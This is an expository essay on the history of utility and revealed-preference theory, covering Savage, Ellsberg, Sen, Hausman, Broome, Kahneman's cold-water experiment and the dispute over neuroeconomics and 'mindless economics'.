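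In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage went in the other direction and started with beliefs. If Ana would rather win 100 dollars on rain than on two heads in a row, she considers rain more likely. If she would rather win it on a single head than on rain, she considers rain less likely than a single head. Her credence in rain is therefore between 0.25 and 0.5, and bets on longer series of tosses can narrow it down. Savage's axioms guarantee that such comparisons fit exactly one probability function. Under the sure-thing principle, his version of independence, if two acts have the same results in some states, the preference between them should depend only on the other states. He could then use the probabilities to derive utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had.

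Savage's method fails if a person's bets don't fit any probabilities. As Moscati and Zappia recount in *Between Worlds*, the economist Daniel Ellsberg designed gambles in 1961 in which several reasonable people deliberately violated Savage's theory. In one, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". The first preference requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires it to be less probable.

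Ramsey changed his mind about what his method measured. In 1926 he took a mentalist view of belief, calling the degree of a belief a causal property of it, roughly the extent to which we are prepared to act on it. In *Probability and Partial Belief*, a short note from 1929, he instead treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

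### How the first readers understood it

Von Neumann and Morgenstern left room for both readings. They thought that all measurement must ultimately rest on some immediate sensation, and that for utility this was the sensation of preferring one thing to another. They compared utility with heat, which people could once judge only as warmer or cooler. But they also wrote that they had practically defined numerical utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate". On this definition, we choose Ana's utility numbers so that she maximizes their expected value, rather than first measuring her satisfaction and then discovering that she maximizes its expected value.

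Milton Friedman and Savage used the theory in 1948 to explain why the same people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. They argued in *The Utility Analysis of Choices Involving Risk* that the theory can be true even if nobody calculates expected utilities, because people only have to "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They compared such people to a good billiard player, whose shots one could predict by assuming that he knows the relevant mathematics. They insisted that the hypothesis should be judged solely by its predictions, even if psychologists find no evidence of calculation.

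In 1952, Friedman and Savage defended their position in *The Expected-Utility Hypothesis and the Measurability of Utility* and argued that the axioms are plausible in themselves. For example, if a doctor would prescribe bed rest for each disease a patient might have, she should prescribe it before she knows which one it is. A strict predictivist can use this argument only as a reason to expect people's choices to satisfy the axioms. Because the axioms are equivalent to the existence of the utility function, Allais's problem counts against "as if" maximization as much as against literal calculation.

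Ellsberg, in *Classic and Current Notions of "Measurable Utility"* (1954), objected that economists were using one word for the results of two different procedures. Jevons's utility was supposed to measure satisfaction, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's was a way to predict choices between gambles. Ana's u(40) = 0.5 shows the difference. The first 40 dollars might please her as much as the next 60, or every dollar might please her equally and she accepts 40 dollars instead of a gamble worth 50 on average because she dislikes risk. Her choices are the same either way. The new utility was cardinal, but differences in it did not have to correspond to differences in satisfaction.

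Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957) lists common fallacies about utility. One is that a person prefers A to B because A has the higher utility. Luce and Raiffa wrote that the order is the reverse: "because A is preferred to B, we assign A the higher utility". Hausman's warning about Ana's coffee makes the same point. Luce and Raiffa also warned against the inference that Ellsberg criticized. Even if going from B to A raises utility more than going from D to C, it doesn't follow that the person would welcome the first change more.

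### When "because" is a mistake

Whether Luce and Raiffa's warning is right depends on what "utility" refers to. Suppose an engineer writes a program that stores the numbers 0, 0.5 and 1 for prizes of 0, 40 and 100 dollars. To choose between gambles, it multiplies each prize's stored number by its probability, adds the results and takes the gamble with the highest total. It will take 40 dollars over a 30% chance of 100 dollars because 0.5 is more than 0.3. If the engineer changes the 0.5 to 0.2, it will take the 30% chance instead.

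A second program has a table that lists which gamble to take from each pair it will ever face. The engineer filled in the table by copying the first program's choices. Both programs choose identically, so von Neumann and Morgenstern's method gives them the same utility function. But the second program takes the 40 dollars because of an entry in its table, not because 0.5 is more than 0.3, since it contains no number for 40 dollars.

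If we define utility from preferences, the warning applies to both programs. We assigned the number 0.5 after looking at the choices, so it can't explain them. If "utility" refers to the stored number, then the first program chooses the 40 dollars because they have more utility, and Luce and Raiffa's reversal is wrong about that program. The utility we assign and the stored number are easy to confuse because the same numeral can stand for both.

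A mentalist could fully accept the warning and still say that Ana takes the 40 dollars because she prefers them, and that 0.5 is only our way of recording that preference.

*Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts* (Cozic and Hill 2015) examines whether the theorems define utility. Meacham and Weisberg argue that they don't, at least if "utility" means how strongly people desire things. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes is hit on the head and wakes up with the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but keeps his own preferences, which they treat as dispositions to choose. He now wants to put Irene Adler in danger, yet does what will keep her safe. The theorem would still assign him his old utilities, which no longer describe what he wants.

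Someone could reply that this is impossible, because a desire that never affects choice is not a desire. Meacham and Weisberg answer that the reply relies on a psychological assumption that is not in the theorem. They also doubt this assumption, because beliefs and desires are connected to fear, anger and much else besides preference. For example, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off a desk.

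### Other rules that fit the same preferences

The theorem does not show how an agent arrives at her preferences, even if they obey every axiom. Meacham and Weisberg point out that we can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but this doesn't make it one.

Suppose that Ben assigns a value of 1 to winning nothing, 2 to winning 40 dollars and 4 to winning 100 dollars. He ranks gambles by raising each prize's value to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. An even chance of 100 dollars or nothing then scores √4 × √1 = 2, so he is indifferent between it and 40 dollars, as Ana is. He will agree with her about every gamble between these prizes, because the logarithms of his values are proportional to her utilities, and adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers. But Ben does not maximize the expected value of his own numbers.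 If he did, he would choose the gamble, which has an expected value of 2.5, over the 40 dollars, which he values at 2.

The theorem's uniqueness result covers only functions that we combine by the expected utility formula, so it does not exclude Ben's values. It means that if we describe Ben as an expected utility maximizer, we must give him Ana's utilities or a rescaled version of them.

Degrees of belief allow the same freedom. Meacham and Weisberg, who credit the philosopher Lyle Zynda (2000) among others with discussing such cases, replace each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. Someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain would then have −⅔ for rain and 2 for no rain. These aren't probabilities, since one is negative and they don't add up to 1. But if she weights utilities by 1 − 1/(c + 2), where c is the new number, the weights are again 0.25 and 0.75, and she makes the same choices.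 Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems don't guarantee that the probabilities they construct are the agent's degrees of belief.

Zynda responded that the different sets of numbers describe the same state of mind, and that only what they have in common is real. On this view, Ana can consider rain less likely than sunshine, but there is no fact about how much less likely. Meacham and Weisberg think this gives up too much. You would hardly hesitate to bet that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than that George W. Bush is an alien, but you might have to think about whether to bet that Bush is an alien or that Dick Cheney is. The natural explanation is that the difference in confidence is large in the first case and small in the second.

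The probabilities are also unique only if the value of a prize does not depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Suppose Ana bets as if the probability of rain were 0.25. She would make the same bets if she thought the probability was 0.5 but money was worth only a third as much to her on rainy days, when she stays at home. Meacham and Weisberg note that standard theorems assume away the second possibility. A mentalist would want to know which is true, and could ask Ana how likely she thinks rain is.

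Friedman and Savage could reply that they never claimed to have found the agent's actual procedure. That is a reasonable position for predicting choices between gambles like those already observed. But a theorist who claims that an agent computes expected utilities needs evidence beyond preferences that obey the axioms, such as the effect of changing a stored number.

### Paying to go in a circle

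The theorem applies only to agents that obey the axioms, and it gives no reason to obey them. One famous argument for transitivity, the money pump, is that an agent with intransitive preferences could accept each trade in a series that leaves it with a sure loss. Writers on AI have since used similar arguments to predict how advanced systems will behave.

Suppose Ana prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, in each case strongly enough to pay a dollar for the swap. She starts with A and 3 dollars.

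| Trade | What she has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Start | A and 3 dollars |
| Pays 1 dollar to swap A for B | B and 2 dollars |
| Pays 1 dollar to swap B for C | C and 1 dollar |
| Pays 1 dollar to swap C for A | A and nothing |

She ends up with what she had at the start but none of her money. The argument assumes that she would rather have A and 3 dollars than A and no money, and that she takes each trade without considering the next. It doesn't depend on whether her preferences are mental states or only dispositions to choose.

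*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* draws a similar series of trades, at a penny each, as a decision tree. If Ana can see the whole tree, she can reason backwards from the last trade. She knows that once she has C, she will pay to get A back. So when she has B and 2 dollars, her choice is between keeping them and ending with A and no money. She prefers B to A, so she keeps them. Knowing this at the start, she pays one dollar for B and stops. Her preferences are still cyclic, but she loses only a dollar to this pump and gets something she prefers in return.

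A money pump that worked on her every time would be an argument against cyclic preferences. If she had no cycles and had complete preferences over a finite set of options, she would have an ordinal utility function. To maximize expected utility, she would also need preferences among gambles that satisfy continuity and independence, but the three trades involve no gambles.

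## Objections to defining preference by choice, 1973–2000

Afriat's theorem starts from purchases, while von Neumann and Morgenstern's starts from preferences. For a behaviorist the difference hardly matters, because to prefer an option is just to choose it or to be disposed to choose it. Amartya Sen objected that people sometimes choose what they don't prefer, and the philosopher Daniel Hausman objected that what people choose depends on what they believe. Sen and the philosopher John Broome also asked how we could tell whether two choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser cares about.

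### Rules, sympathy and commitment

In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, Sen (1973) used the prisoner's dilemma to make his case. Suppose the police question Ana and Ben in separate rooms. Each can confess or keep quiet, and their prison sentences depend on what both of them do.

| | Ben keeps quiet | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps quiet | 2 years each | Ana 20 years, Ben none |
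| Ana confesses | Ana none, Ben 20 years | 10 years each |

If Ana cares only about her own sentence, she does better by confessing, whatever Ben does. She goes free instead of serving 2 years if he keeps quiet, and she serves 10 years instead of 20 if he confesses. Ben is in the same position, so both confess and serve 10 years each. But if both grew up with a rule against informing on a partner and follow it here, they serve only 2 years each.

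An observer who infers preferences from choices will get Ana's and Ben's wrong. Ana expected Ben to keep quiet and kept quiet herself, so the observer would conclude that she prefers 2 years in prison to going free at Ben's expense. She would rather go free, but she kept quiet because of the rule. Sen pointed out that people can all end up better off, by their real preferences, when they act as if they had different ones.

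Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, uses the example of torture to separate two reasons for helping others. If you act because knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel sick, you act from sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel worse off, but you think it is wrong and are ready to act to stop it, that is commitment. Sympathy fits easily into a theory of self-interest, since your own welfare rises when the torture stops. But when you act from commitment, you may choose what you believe will leave you worse off. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, notes that commitment interests Sen more because it is a greater threat to the orthodox theory.

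Sen also tells a story about two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy lets the second choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first boy complains that this is unfair. The second asks which apple he would have taken, and the first says the small one, of course. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the small one.

If preference means what a person would choose, the second boy is right that the first has no reason to complain. The first boy would have chosen the small apple, so he preferred it, and he has it. But he is angry, and Sen takes this as a sign that he would have chosen it from commitment. If he had acted from sympathy, because the other boy's pleasure pleased him, he would have lost nothing. So defining preference by dispositions to choose, rather than by actual choices, does not solve the problem.

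Economists can reply by broadening "preference" to include commitments. Ana then prefers keeping quiet to informing, all things considered, and the boy prefers good manners to a large apple. Sen grants that the word can be defined this way, but objects that a single-minded egoist, a "raving altruist" and a class-conscious militant will then all appear to be maximizing their own utility, as long as their choices are consistent. He calls this "a remarkably mute theory", because it explains behaviour by preferences and defines preferences by behaviour.

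Sen agreed with Samuelson that the theory is not meaningless, since people's choices could turn out to be inconsistent, but he doubted that inconsistency is easy to detect outside a laboratory. If Ana buys rice on Monday and beans on Tuesday at the same prices, she may be inconsistent, but she may also like variety, or her tastes may have changed overnight. Sen thought that a poll of economists would find some who believed that nothing could refute the theory, others who believed that the facts could refute it but hadn't yet, and others who believed that it was obviously false.

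The importance of Sen's answer depends on what we use the word "preference" for. A behaviorist who only wants to summarize and predict choices can accept that the theory leaves out motives. But economists also use choices to judge whether people are better off, and the broader definition removes the basis for that. If Ana gives 100 dollars to flood victims, her preference in the broad sense is the same whether she gained by it or made a sacrifice.

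Mentalists can also use the broader definition. They can say that Ana's ranking reflects both her wish to go free and her rule against informing, and that this ranking moves her to keep quiet. This explanation isn't circular, because she could have kept quiet for some other reason, such as fear of Ben's friends. Sen's charge of circularity applies only to people who define the ranking by what she does.

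### Choosing on a false belief

Suppose Ana eats a spoonful of green paste at a buffet, thinking it is avocado. It is wasabi, which she can't stand. Her choice doesn't reveal a preference between the options she actually had. If it did, she would prefer eating a spoonful of wasabi to not eating one, and we should expect her to take another, but she won't once she has tasted it.

Beliefs matter as much when they are true. Dietrich and List explain why Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino at Starbucks by citing his preference for coffee and his belief that Starbucks has coffee and his office does not. If he had believed the office had coffee, he could have stayed there with the same preference.

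A single choice therefore fits many combinations of belief and preference. Suppose eating nothing has a utility of 0 for Ana and eating avocado has a utility of 1. If eating wasabi has a utility of −9, she will try the paste only if her credence that it is avocado is above 0.9. If eating wasabi has a utility of −0.2, she will try the paste even if her credence that it is avocado is only 0.2, since 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−0.2) = 0.04. When we see her eat the paste, we can't tell whether she hates wasabi and was nearly certain the paste was avocado, or only mildly dislikes wasabi and had serious doubts.

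More choices would help, since Ramsey's and Savage's methods recover both credences and utilities from bets. But these methods assume that money is worth as much to Ana in any weather, and they also require her to understand what she is choosing. When we offer her 10 dollars if the paste is avocado, her response shows how confident she is only if she believes that we will pay. We could offer another bet on whether we will pay, but she would have to believe that we would pay out on that one too.

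Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concludes that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks its defenders reasonably wanted economic theories to be testable, but mistook this for a requirement that economists never mention subjective states. We can test claims about such states without observing them. For example, suppose we claim that Ana hates wasabi and takes some green paste only because she thinks it is avocado. She should then leave the paste alone once a sign labels it "wasabi". If she reads the sign, believes it and still takes the paste, our claim was wrong.

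### Preferences between outcomes nobody can choose between

Hausman argues that game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, makes the problem especially clear. A game theorist assigns each player a utility for every outcome, including outcomes the player never gets to choose between.

The prisoner's dilemma has four outcomes, which make six pairs. Ana's choice can reveal her preference only in the two pairs where Ben does the same thing in both outcomes. If she knows that he will keep quiet, her choice shows whether she prefers 2 years in prison or none. If she knows that he will confess, it shows whether she prefers 20 years or 10. In the other four pairs, Ben's action differs between the outcomes, and Ana doesn't control it. She therefore never chooses between 2 years each and 10 years each, but the game is a dilemma only because both players prefer 2 years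 each to 10 years each.

A behaviorist might reply that we don't need this preference to predict what Ana does, since only comparisons within a column affect her decision. That is true when she and Ben choose separately, but not when Ana goes first and Ben hears what she did before he decides. If she expects him to copy her, she is choosing between 2 years each and 10 years each, and she keeps quiet. If she expects him to confess in any case, she is choosing between 20 years and 10, and she confesses. To predict her choice, a game theorist needs her utilities for outcomes in both columns and her beliefs about Ben. Her choice alone doesn't show which outcomes she was comparing.

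The behaviorist can appeal to what Ana would choose in other situations. She doesn't prefer eating wasabi, because she would have refused it if she had known what it was. She prefers 2 years each to 10 years each, because she would pick 2 years each if she could decide for both prisoners. These claims are only about what she would choose, so they fit the definition of behaviorism about utility.

The repair has two problems, though. We can't observe Ana's choice for both prisoners, just as we can't observe King Charles's choice about NATO. The appeal to full information also uses the word "known", which refers to a mental state. A behaviorist could try to define knowledge in terms of behavior too, but what Ana does when she knows that the paste is wasabi depends on what she wants. The definition would then be circular, because her preferences would be defined using her beliefs, and her beliefs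 using her preferences.

Moving the choice to Ana can also change what she is choosing. Suppose the worst thing about serving 20 years, for her, is Ben's betrayal. If she picks that outcome from a list, Ben has not betrayed her, so it is no longer the outcome we wanted to ask about.

The position that remains after the argument from belief combines behaviorism about preference with mentalism about belief. It is coherent, but it gives up Samuelson's 1938 aim of a theory of demand based only on prices and quantities. In a later reply to the argument, Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts a limited mentalism about the options that agents face.

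### Declining the last apple

Even if we know what a person believes, we still have to decide when two of her choices conflict. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) discusses another polite dinner guest, who takes an apple when the bowl contains two but declines when it contains only one. Let x be having nothing, y the apple that is there on both occasions, and z the other apple. She chooses y from the menu {x, y, z} but x from {x, y}.

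These choices violate the weak axiom of revealed preference, because she first took the apple when she could have had nothing, then took nothing when she could have had the apple. They also violate a simpler condition, that someone who picks an option from a long menu should still pick it after we remove some of the others.

But there is nothing odd about the guest. She likes apples and doesn't want to take the last one.

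Luce and Raiffa had described a similar case in 1957. A man in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon rather than steak because he doubts that the cook can prepare steak well. The waiter then mentions that they also have snails and frogs' legs. The man detests both, but he changes his order to steak because a restaurant that serves such things probably has a good cook. The longer menu changes his beliefs about the steak, whereas Sen's guest learns nothing new about the apple, and the added option changes only what she would be doing by taking it.

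Sen concludes that the idea of purely internal consistency is "essentially confused", because choices, unlike statements, cannot contradict each other on their own. Choosing y on one occasion and x on another is contradictory only if the first choice implies that y is better than x and the second implies the reverse. Whether they do depends on what the person is trying to do, so we have to refer to her objectives, values or norms.

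The standard reply is to describe the options more finely. Suppose we distinguish taking an apple when another remains from taking the last apple, and assign these utilities:

- taking an apple and leaving one: 2
- taking nothing: 1
- taking the last apple: 0

The guest now maximizes utility on both occasions, and the inconsistency is gone. Option individuation means deciding which differences make two options count as different. Hudík observes in *When x Becomes x′* that choice theorists have no systematic way to tell when an option remains the same from one menu to the next, so they rely on intuition and modeling skill.

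The same method can make both popular choices in Allais's problem maximize expected utility. Suppose one million dollars has a utility of 1, five million 1.2, and nothing 0. Someone who turns down a sure million and wins nothing might regret it bitterly, so suppose that outcome has a utility of −2. The first gamble then has an expected utility of 0.10 × 1.2 + 0.89 × 1 + 0.01 × (−2) = 0.99, which is less than the sure million's 1. In the second choice there is no sure million to regret turning down, so winning nothing still has a utility of 0. A 10% chance of five million therefore has an expected utility of 0.12, compared with 0.11 for an 11% chance of one million.

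### Broome's limit on redescription

In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome argued that we can't allow redescription without limit, because the axioms would then rule out nothing. Suppose the description of every option includes the whole menu it came from. "The apple from a menu of three" is then a different option from "the apple from a menu of two". No option appears on two menus, so no choice can conflict with another. We can give 1 to each option a person chose and 0 to each she passed over, and she will have maximized utility whatever she did.

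This would also defeat the money pump in which Ana paid 3 dollars to get back to A. If we count "A after giving up C" as different from the A she started with, she has bought something new and her preferences need not be cyclic. The same difficulty later came up in arguments that advanced AI systems will maximize expected utility.

Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering in the Alps, because mountaineering frightens him. He prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. His preferences form a cycle. Maurice can defend himself by distinguishing between staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the Alps. His ranking, from best to worst, is then:

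1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. the Alps
4. home, having turned down the Alps

Transitivity now requires Maurice to prefer the first option to the fourth. But he can never choose between them, because both involve staying at home and differ only in which trip he was offered, which is not up to him. Broome called such preferences nonpractical. If Maurice's choices are the only evidence, we will never catch him violating transitivity, because no choice can reveal the only preference that could violate it.

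Broome proposed that we distinguish two outcomes only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. It is rational to care about cowardice, so Maurice may distinguish two ways of staying at home, and his preferences are consistent. A second man might make the same three choices but not mind being a coward, saying only that home is a different option when the Alps are the alternative. Broome's rule requires us to treat his two ways of staying at home as one outcome, so his preferences are cyclic and irrational.

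The two men make identical choices, but Broome's rule treats them differently because it depends on what there is reason to care about, which no record of choices contains. We could instead distinguish outcomes whenever the agent in fact cares about the difference, whether or not it is rational to. This avoids a judgment about what people should care about, but it requires us to know what Maurice does care about, and his choices don't show that, since the second man makes the same ones.

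Broome used the argument against what he called moderate Humeanism, the view that any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. If we can't tell which preferences are coherent until we know which ones it is rational to have, a Humean can't use coherence as the only test. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, defends moderate Humeanism by arguing that decision theory assumes the description of a decision problem captures everything relevant to the agent, so it doesn't address whether the description is legitimate. This protects the Humean, but the behaviorist still needs to find out what is relevant to the agent.

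A behaviorist can instead reject extreme redescription because it makes the theory useless for prediction. If we describe the guest as avoiding the last apple, we can predict that she will probably decline the last pear too, and that she may accept the last apple if her host is carrying in another full bowl. We can't predict either if we describe her only as declining "the apple from a menu of two". An economist can therefore prefer the description that predicts more choices with fewer distinctions, without asking what the guest cares about or whether she is right to care about it.

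This is a good reason not to describe options by their menus, and economists do roughly this when they record kilos of rice and beans but not the day of the week. But it doesn't give the behaviorist a standard of consistency. If the guest takes the last pear, the economist can call her inconsistent or look for a further difference between apples and pears. Including that difference in the description might predict her later choices better, but better predictions would not show whether the difference gave her a reason to choose as she did.

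## The dispute over "mindless economics", 1993–2010

Sen, Hausman and Broome argued mostly from invented cases, such as the guest who declines the last apple. In the 1990s psychologists added experiments in which they recorded how people felt and then let them choose. Neuroscientists soon began recording the activity of brain cells while animals made choices, and some economists wanted to rebuild their theories on such measurements. In 2005 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer replied that economics should stay "mindless".

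### Choosing the longer pain

Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, had 32 male students put a hand in painfully cold water in two trials. The short trial lasted 60 seconds, with the water at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began the same way but continued for another 30 seconds, while the experimenters warmed the water by about one degree without telling the student. Students rated their discomfort by turning a dial from 0 to 14. After 60 seconds, the average rating was almost the same in both trials, 8.44 and 8.34. During the last 30 seconds of the long trial it fell by 2.65 points but stayed well above zero, so those seconds were still unpleasant.

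The students expected a third trial and could pick which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 picked the long one. Someone who only wanted to avoid pain would have picked the short one, because the long trial contained all the pain of the short one and 30 seconds more. In a replication without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, so the dial didn't cause the result.

Kahneman and colleagues explain the choice by how people remember episodes. In an earlier study, people read discomfort ratings that someone had supposedly given every five minutes, and judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less bad than 2, 5, 8. The longer series has a higher total, 19 against 15, but a lower average of the worst and last ratings, 6 against 8. The cold-water results fit the same pattern. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points at the end of the long trial, 17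 chose to repeat it. The other 11, who felt little or no relief, split 6 to 5 in favour of the short trial.

Hausman's point about beliefs applies here too, so the students' choice doesn't show that they preferred more pain to less. Most of them said afterwards, wrongly, that the long trial had caused less discomfort overall. A student who wanted to avoid pain could therefore choose the long trial because he misremembered which one had hurt more. Kahneman and colleagues call the choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who chose the long trial would have turned down a dry towel after 60 seconds, though they didn't test this.

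### Experienced utility and decision utility

In 1997 Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin distinguished two meanings of "utility" in *Back to Bentham?*. Experienced utility is the felt quality of an experience over time, roughly what Bentham meant. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a decision, and economists infer it from choices. For the 22 students, the long trial had the lower experienced utility but the higher decision utility.

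The paper also revived Edgeworth's measure, the area under a curve of momentary pleasure. If u(t) is how good or bad the experience is at time t, the total utility of an episode is

∫ u(t) dt.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin derived this formula from rules for comparing episodes, such as the rule that an extra moment of pain always makes an episode worse. To use the formula to compare a discomfort of 8 for one minute with a discomfort of 4 for two, we must know whether 8 is twice as bad as 4, and a student who turns a dial to 8 hasn't told us that. The cold-water experiment avoids this problem because the long trial includes the short one, so we need to know only that the extra 30 seconds hurt.

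A mentalist like Dietrich or List, who does not require a preference to be a feeling, could say that the students really preferred to repeat the long trial because of a misleading memory, and that this preference caused their choice. A behaviorist can also accept the experiment, and say that "decision utility" summarizes what the students chose. The experiment is more of a problem for economists who infer from a choice that the chooser is better off.

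### Looking for value in the brain

Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 on monkeys that chose between two juices in varying amounts. Suppose a monkey chooses one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple juice, chooses four drops of apple over one of grape, and is indifferent between one drop of grape and three of apple. For this monkey, a drop of grape juice is worth three drops of apple juice.

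While the monkeys chose, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded single cells in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region of the brain just above the eyes. The firing rate of some cells varied with the value of one of the juices offered. In other cells it varied with the value of whichever juice the monkey chose. In our example, such a cell would respond about equally to one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice. The responses did not depend on where the offers appeared or which way the monkey had to move.

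A mentalist would hope to find a quantity like this inside the animal, one that rises and falls with the utility we infer from its choices. But the experimenters used those choices to work out how many drops of apple juice equalled one of grape, so the cells did not provide an independent scale. Recording the cells also can't show that they help cause the choice. Showing that would take an intervention like the engineer's change to the stored number 0.5.

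Camerer, Loewenstein and Prelec (2004), in *Neuroeconomics*, wanted economists to use neuroscience. Jevons had doubted in 1871 that anyone would ever measure feelings directly, but Camerer and colleagues thought neuroscience was beginning to prove him wrong. They said economists could either add variables from neuroscience to existing models or ask what economics would have looked like if its founders had known how the brain works. They stressed that much behaviour is automatic or emotional, while economic models describe people as if they deliberated. They also argued that wanting a thing and liking it depend on different brain systems. If so, an addict may strongly want a drug that he no longer enjoys, and giving people what they want may not make them better off.

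### Risk aversion with and without the amygdala

In *The Case for Mindless Economics*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) attacked this program for claiming that evidence about the mind or brain can refute economic models and that economists need a measure of welfare other than choice. They did not object to economists getting ideas from psychology.

Their main argument against the first claim is that economists and psychologists use the same words to ask different questions. In *The Idea of Neuroeconomics*, a set of slides on his joint work with Pesendorfer, Gul compares two statements about risk aversion. According to Camerer and colleagues, much risk-averse behaviour comes from fear, which comes largely from the amygdala, a part of the brain. According to a finance textbook, a person is risk averse exactly when her von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is concave. Ana is risk averse in the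 textbook's sense because she accepts 40 dollars in place of a gamble worth 50 on average. She would still be risk averse in that sense if a scan showed no activity in her amygdala as she chose. Gul concludes that brain data can't refute economic models, because the models make no assumptions about the brain.

Econlib's *A Verdict on Mindless Economics* (2006) compares this to a study of cats, which can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers. The review accepts the principle but criticizes Gul and Pesendorfer for nearly defining economics as a separate subject.

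Gul and Pesendorfer also pose a dilemma for anyone who proposes a new economic theory because of psychological evidence. If the theory predicts new choices, economists can test it by observing choices. If it doesn't, the change is "vacuous". In a passage that Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) quotes, they add that "the testable implications of a theory are its content", and that the evidence that inspired it then becomes irrelevant. This combines the claim about evidence with the claim about meaning, which Dietrich and List separate.

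### Temptation on a menu

The best support for Gul and Pesendorfer is that economists can study many psychological phenomena through choices alone, as David Kreps did in his 1979 work on flexibility. Suppose Ana will buy an expensive car only if she wins a lottery. She would rather keep both options open than commit now to buying or not buying. Kreps worked out which preferences among menus of options are consistent with being unsure what one will want later, without asking people how unsure they feel.

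Gul and Pesendorfer's own theory of temptation, which they published in 2001, explains why someone might want fewer options. Suppose Ana picks a restaurant in the morning and orders at noon. In the morning she thinks she should eat salad, but she knows that a hamburger will tempt her. We give each dish x a number u(x) for how good she considers it in the morning, and a number v(x) for how tempting it is. The value of a menu A is

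U(A) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(x),

where we take each maximum over the dishes on the menu. She orders the dish with the highest u + v, and the last term makes a menu worse if it contains a tempting dish. Let u be 3 for salad and 1 for the hamburger, and let v be 0 for salad and 1 for the hamburger.

| Menu | What she orders | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 3 − 0 = 3 |
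| Salad and hamburger | Salad | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| Hamburger only | Hamburger | 2 − 1 = 1 |

Ana orders salad at either of the first two restaurants, but she will pay to go to the one without hamburgers. In the usual theory, an option she won't take can't make a menu worse. Her choice of restaurant therefore shows that resisting the hamburger makes her worse off, and an economist can observe that choice without scanning her brain.

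Gul and Pesendorfer applied the same method to a theory by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which people evaluate options by comparing them with what they expect to get. Someone who expected a mug would feel its loss if she took a pen instead, and likewise if she expected the pen and took the mug. In the theory, a person may choose an option if, once she expects it, nothing else on offer looks better to her. Kőszegi and Rabin describe the feeling of loss as a real experience and want psychology to determine which features people compare when they evaluate a good.

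Gul's slides prove that the theory allows exactly the choices that fit some complete ranking, which need not be transitive. The ranking places the mug at least as high as the pen if someone who expects the mug would keep it rather than switch to the pen, and likewise for the pen. It is complete because the theory assumes that if someone who expects the pen would not keep it, someone who expects the mug would keep the mug. At least one of the two therefore ranks at least as high as the other. As far as choices go, adding expectations and losses amounts to giving up transitivity.

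The slides concede that Kőszegi and Rabin would find this irrelevant. They are interested in the feeling itself, partly because people may give it too much weight. If Ana keeps the mug to avoid a ten-second pang, she may be making a mistake, and the intransitive ranking leaves that out.

The proof also lets economists decide which features of the mug and the pen Ana compares. If psychologists could establish those features in advance, the theory would rule out some rankings that the proof allows. Evidence that is not about choices would then help determine what the theory predicts about choices, which Gul and Pesendorfer should welcome.

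### What brain scans and surveys could add

In *The case for mindful economics*, Camerer answers that economics is separate from psychology only by definition, and that "there is no debating a definition". He thinks economists should predict important choices and use whatever helps them do so.

Gul and Pesendorfer had written that Camerer and colleagues had no example of a choice parameter, such as a measure of risk aversion, that anyone had observed through brain imaging. Camerer says this was wrong. Ming Hsu, Camerer and others had studied gambles like those with Ellsberg's urn, in which people avoid unknown probabilities. They used each person's choices to estimate a number for how strongly she avoided them, and found that people who avoided them less had less activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex. They extrapolated this relationship to zero activity and calculated that patients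 with damage to the region should have a value of 0.85. The estimate from choices such patients later made was 0.82.

The researchers used choices both to estimate the parameter and to check the prediction, so the study meets Gul and Pesendorfer's requirement that choices test a theory. But the prediction about the patients relied on scans of other people, which counts against Gul and Pesendorfer's claim that a parameter "can only be revealed through choice behavior". The study doesn't show that scans usually work this well, and a single pair of numbers could be close by luck.

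Camerer also notes that about a dozen theories can explain the choices people usually make with Ellsberg's urn. Economists could test all of them on contracts, share prices and shopping, but he suggests that dropping those that don't fit the evidence about the brain might take less work. He adds that a company with a completely new product has no past purchases to predict demand from.

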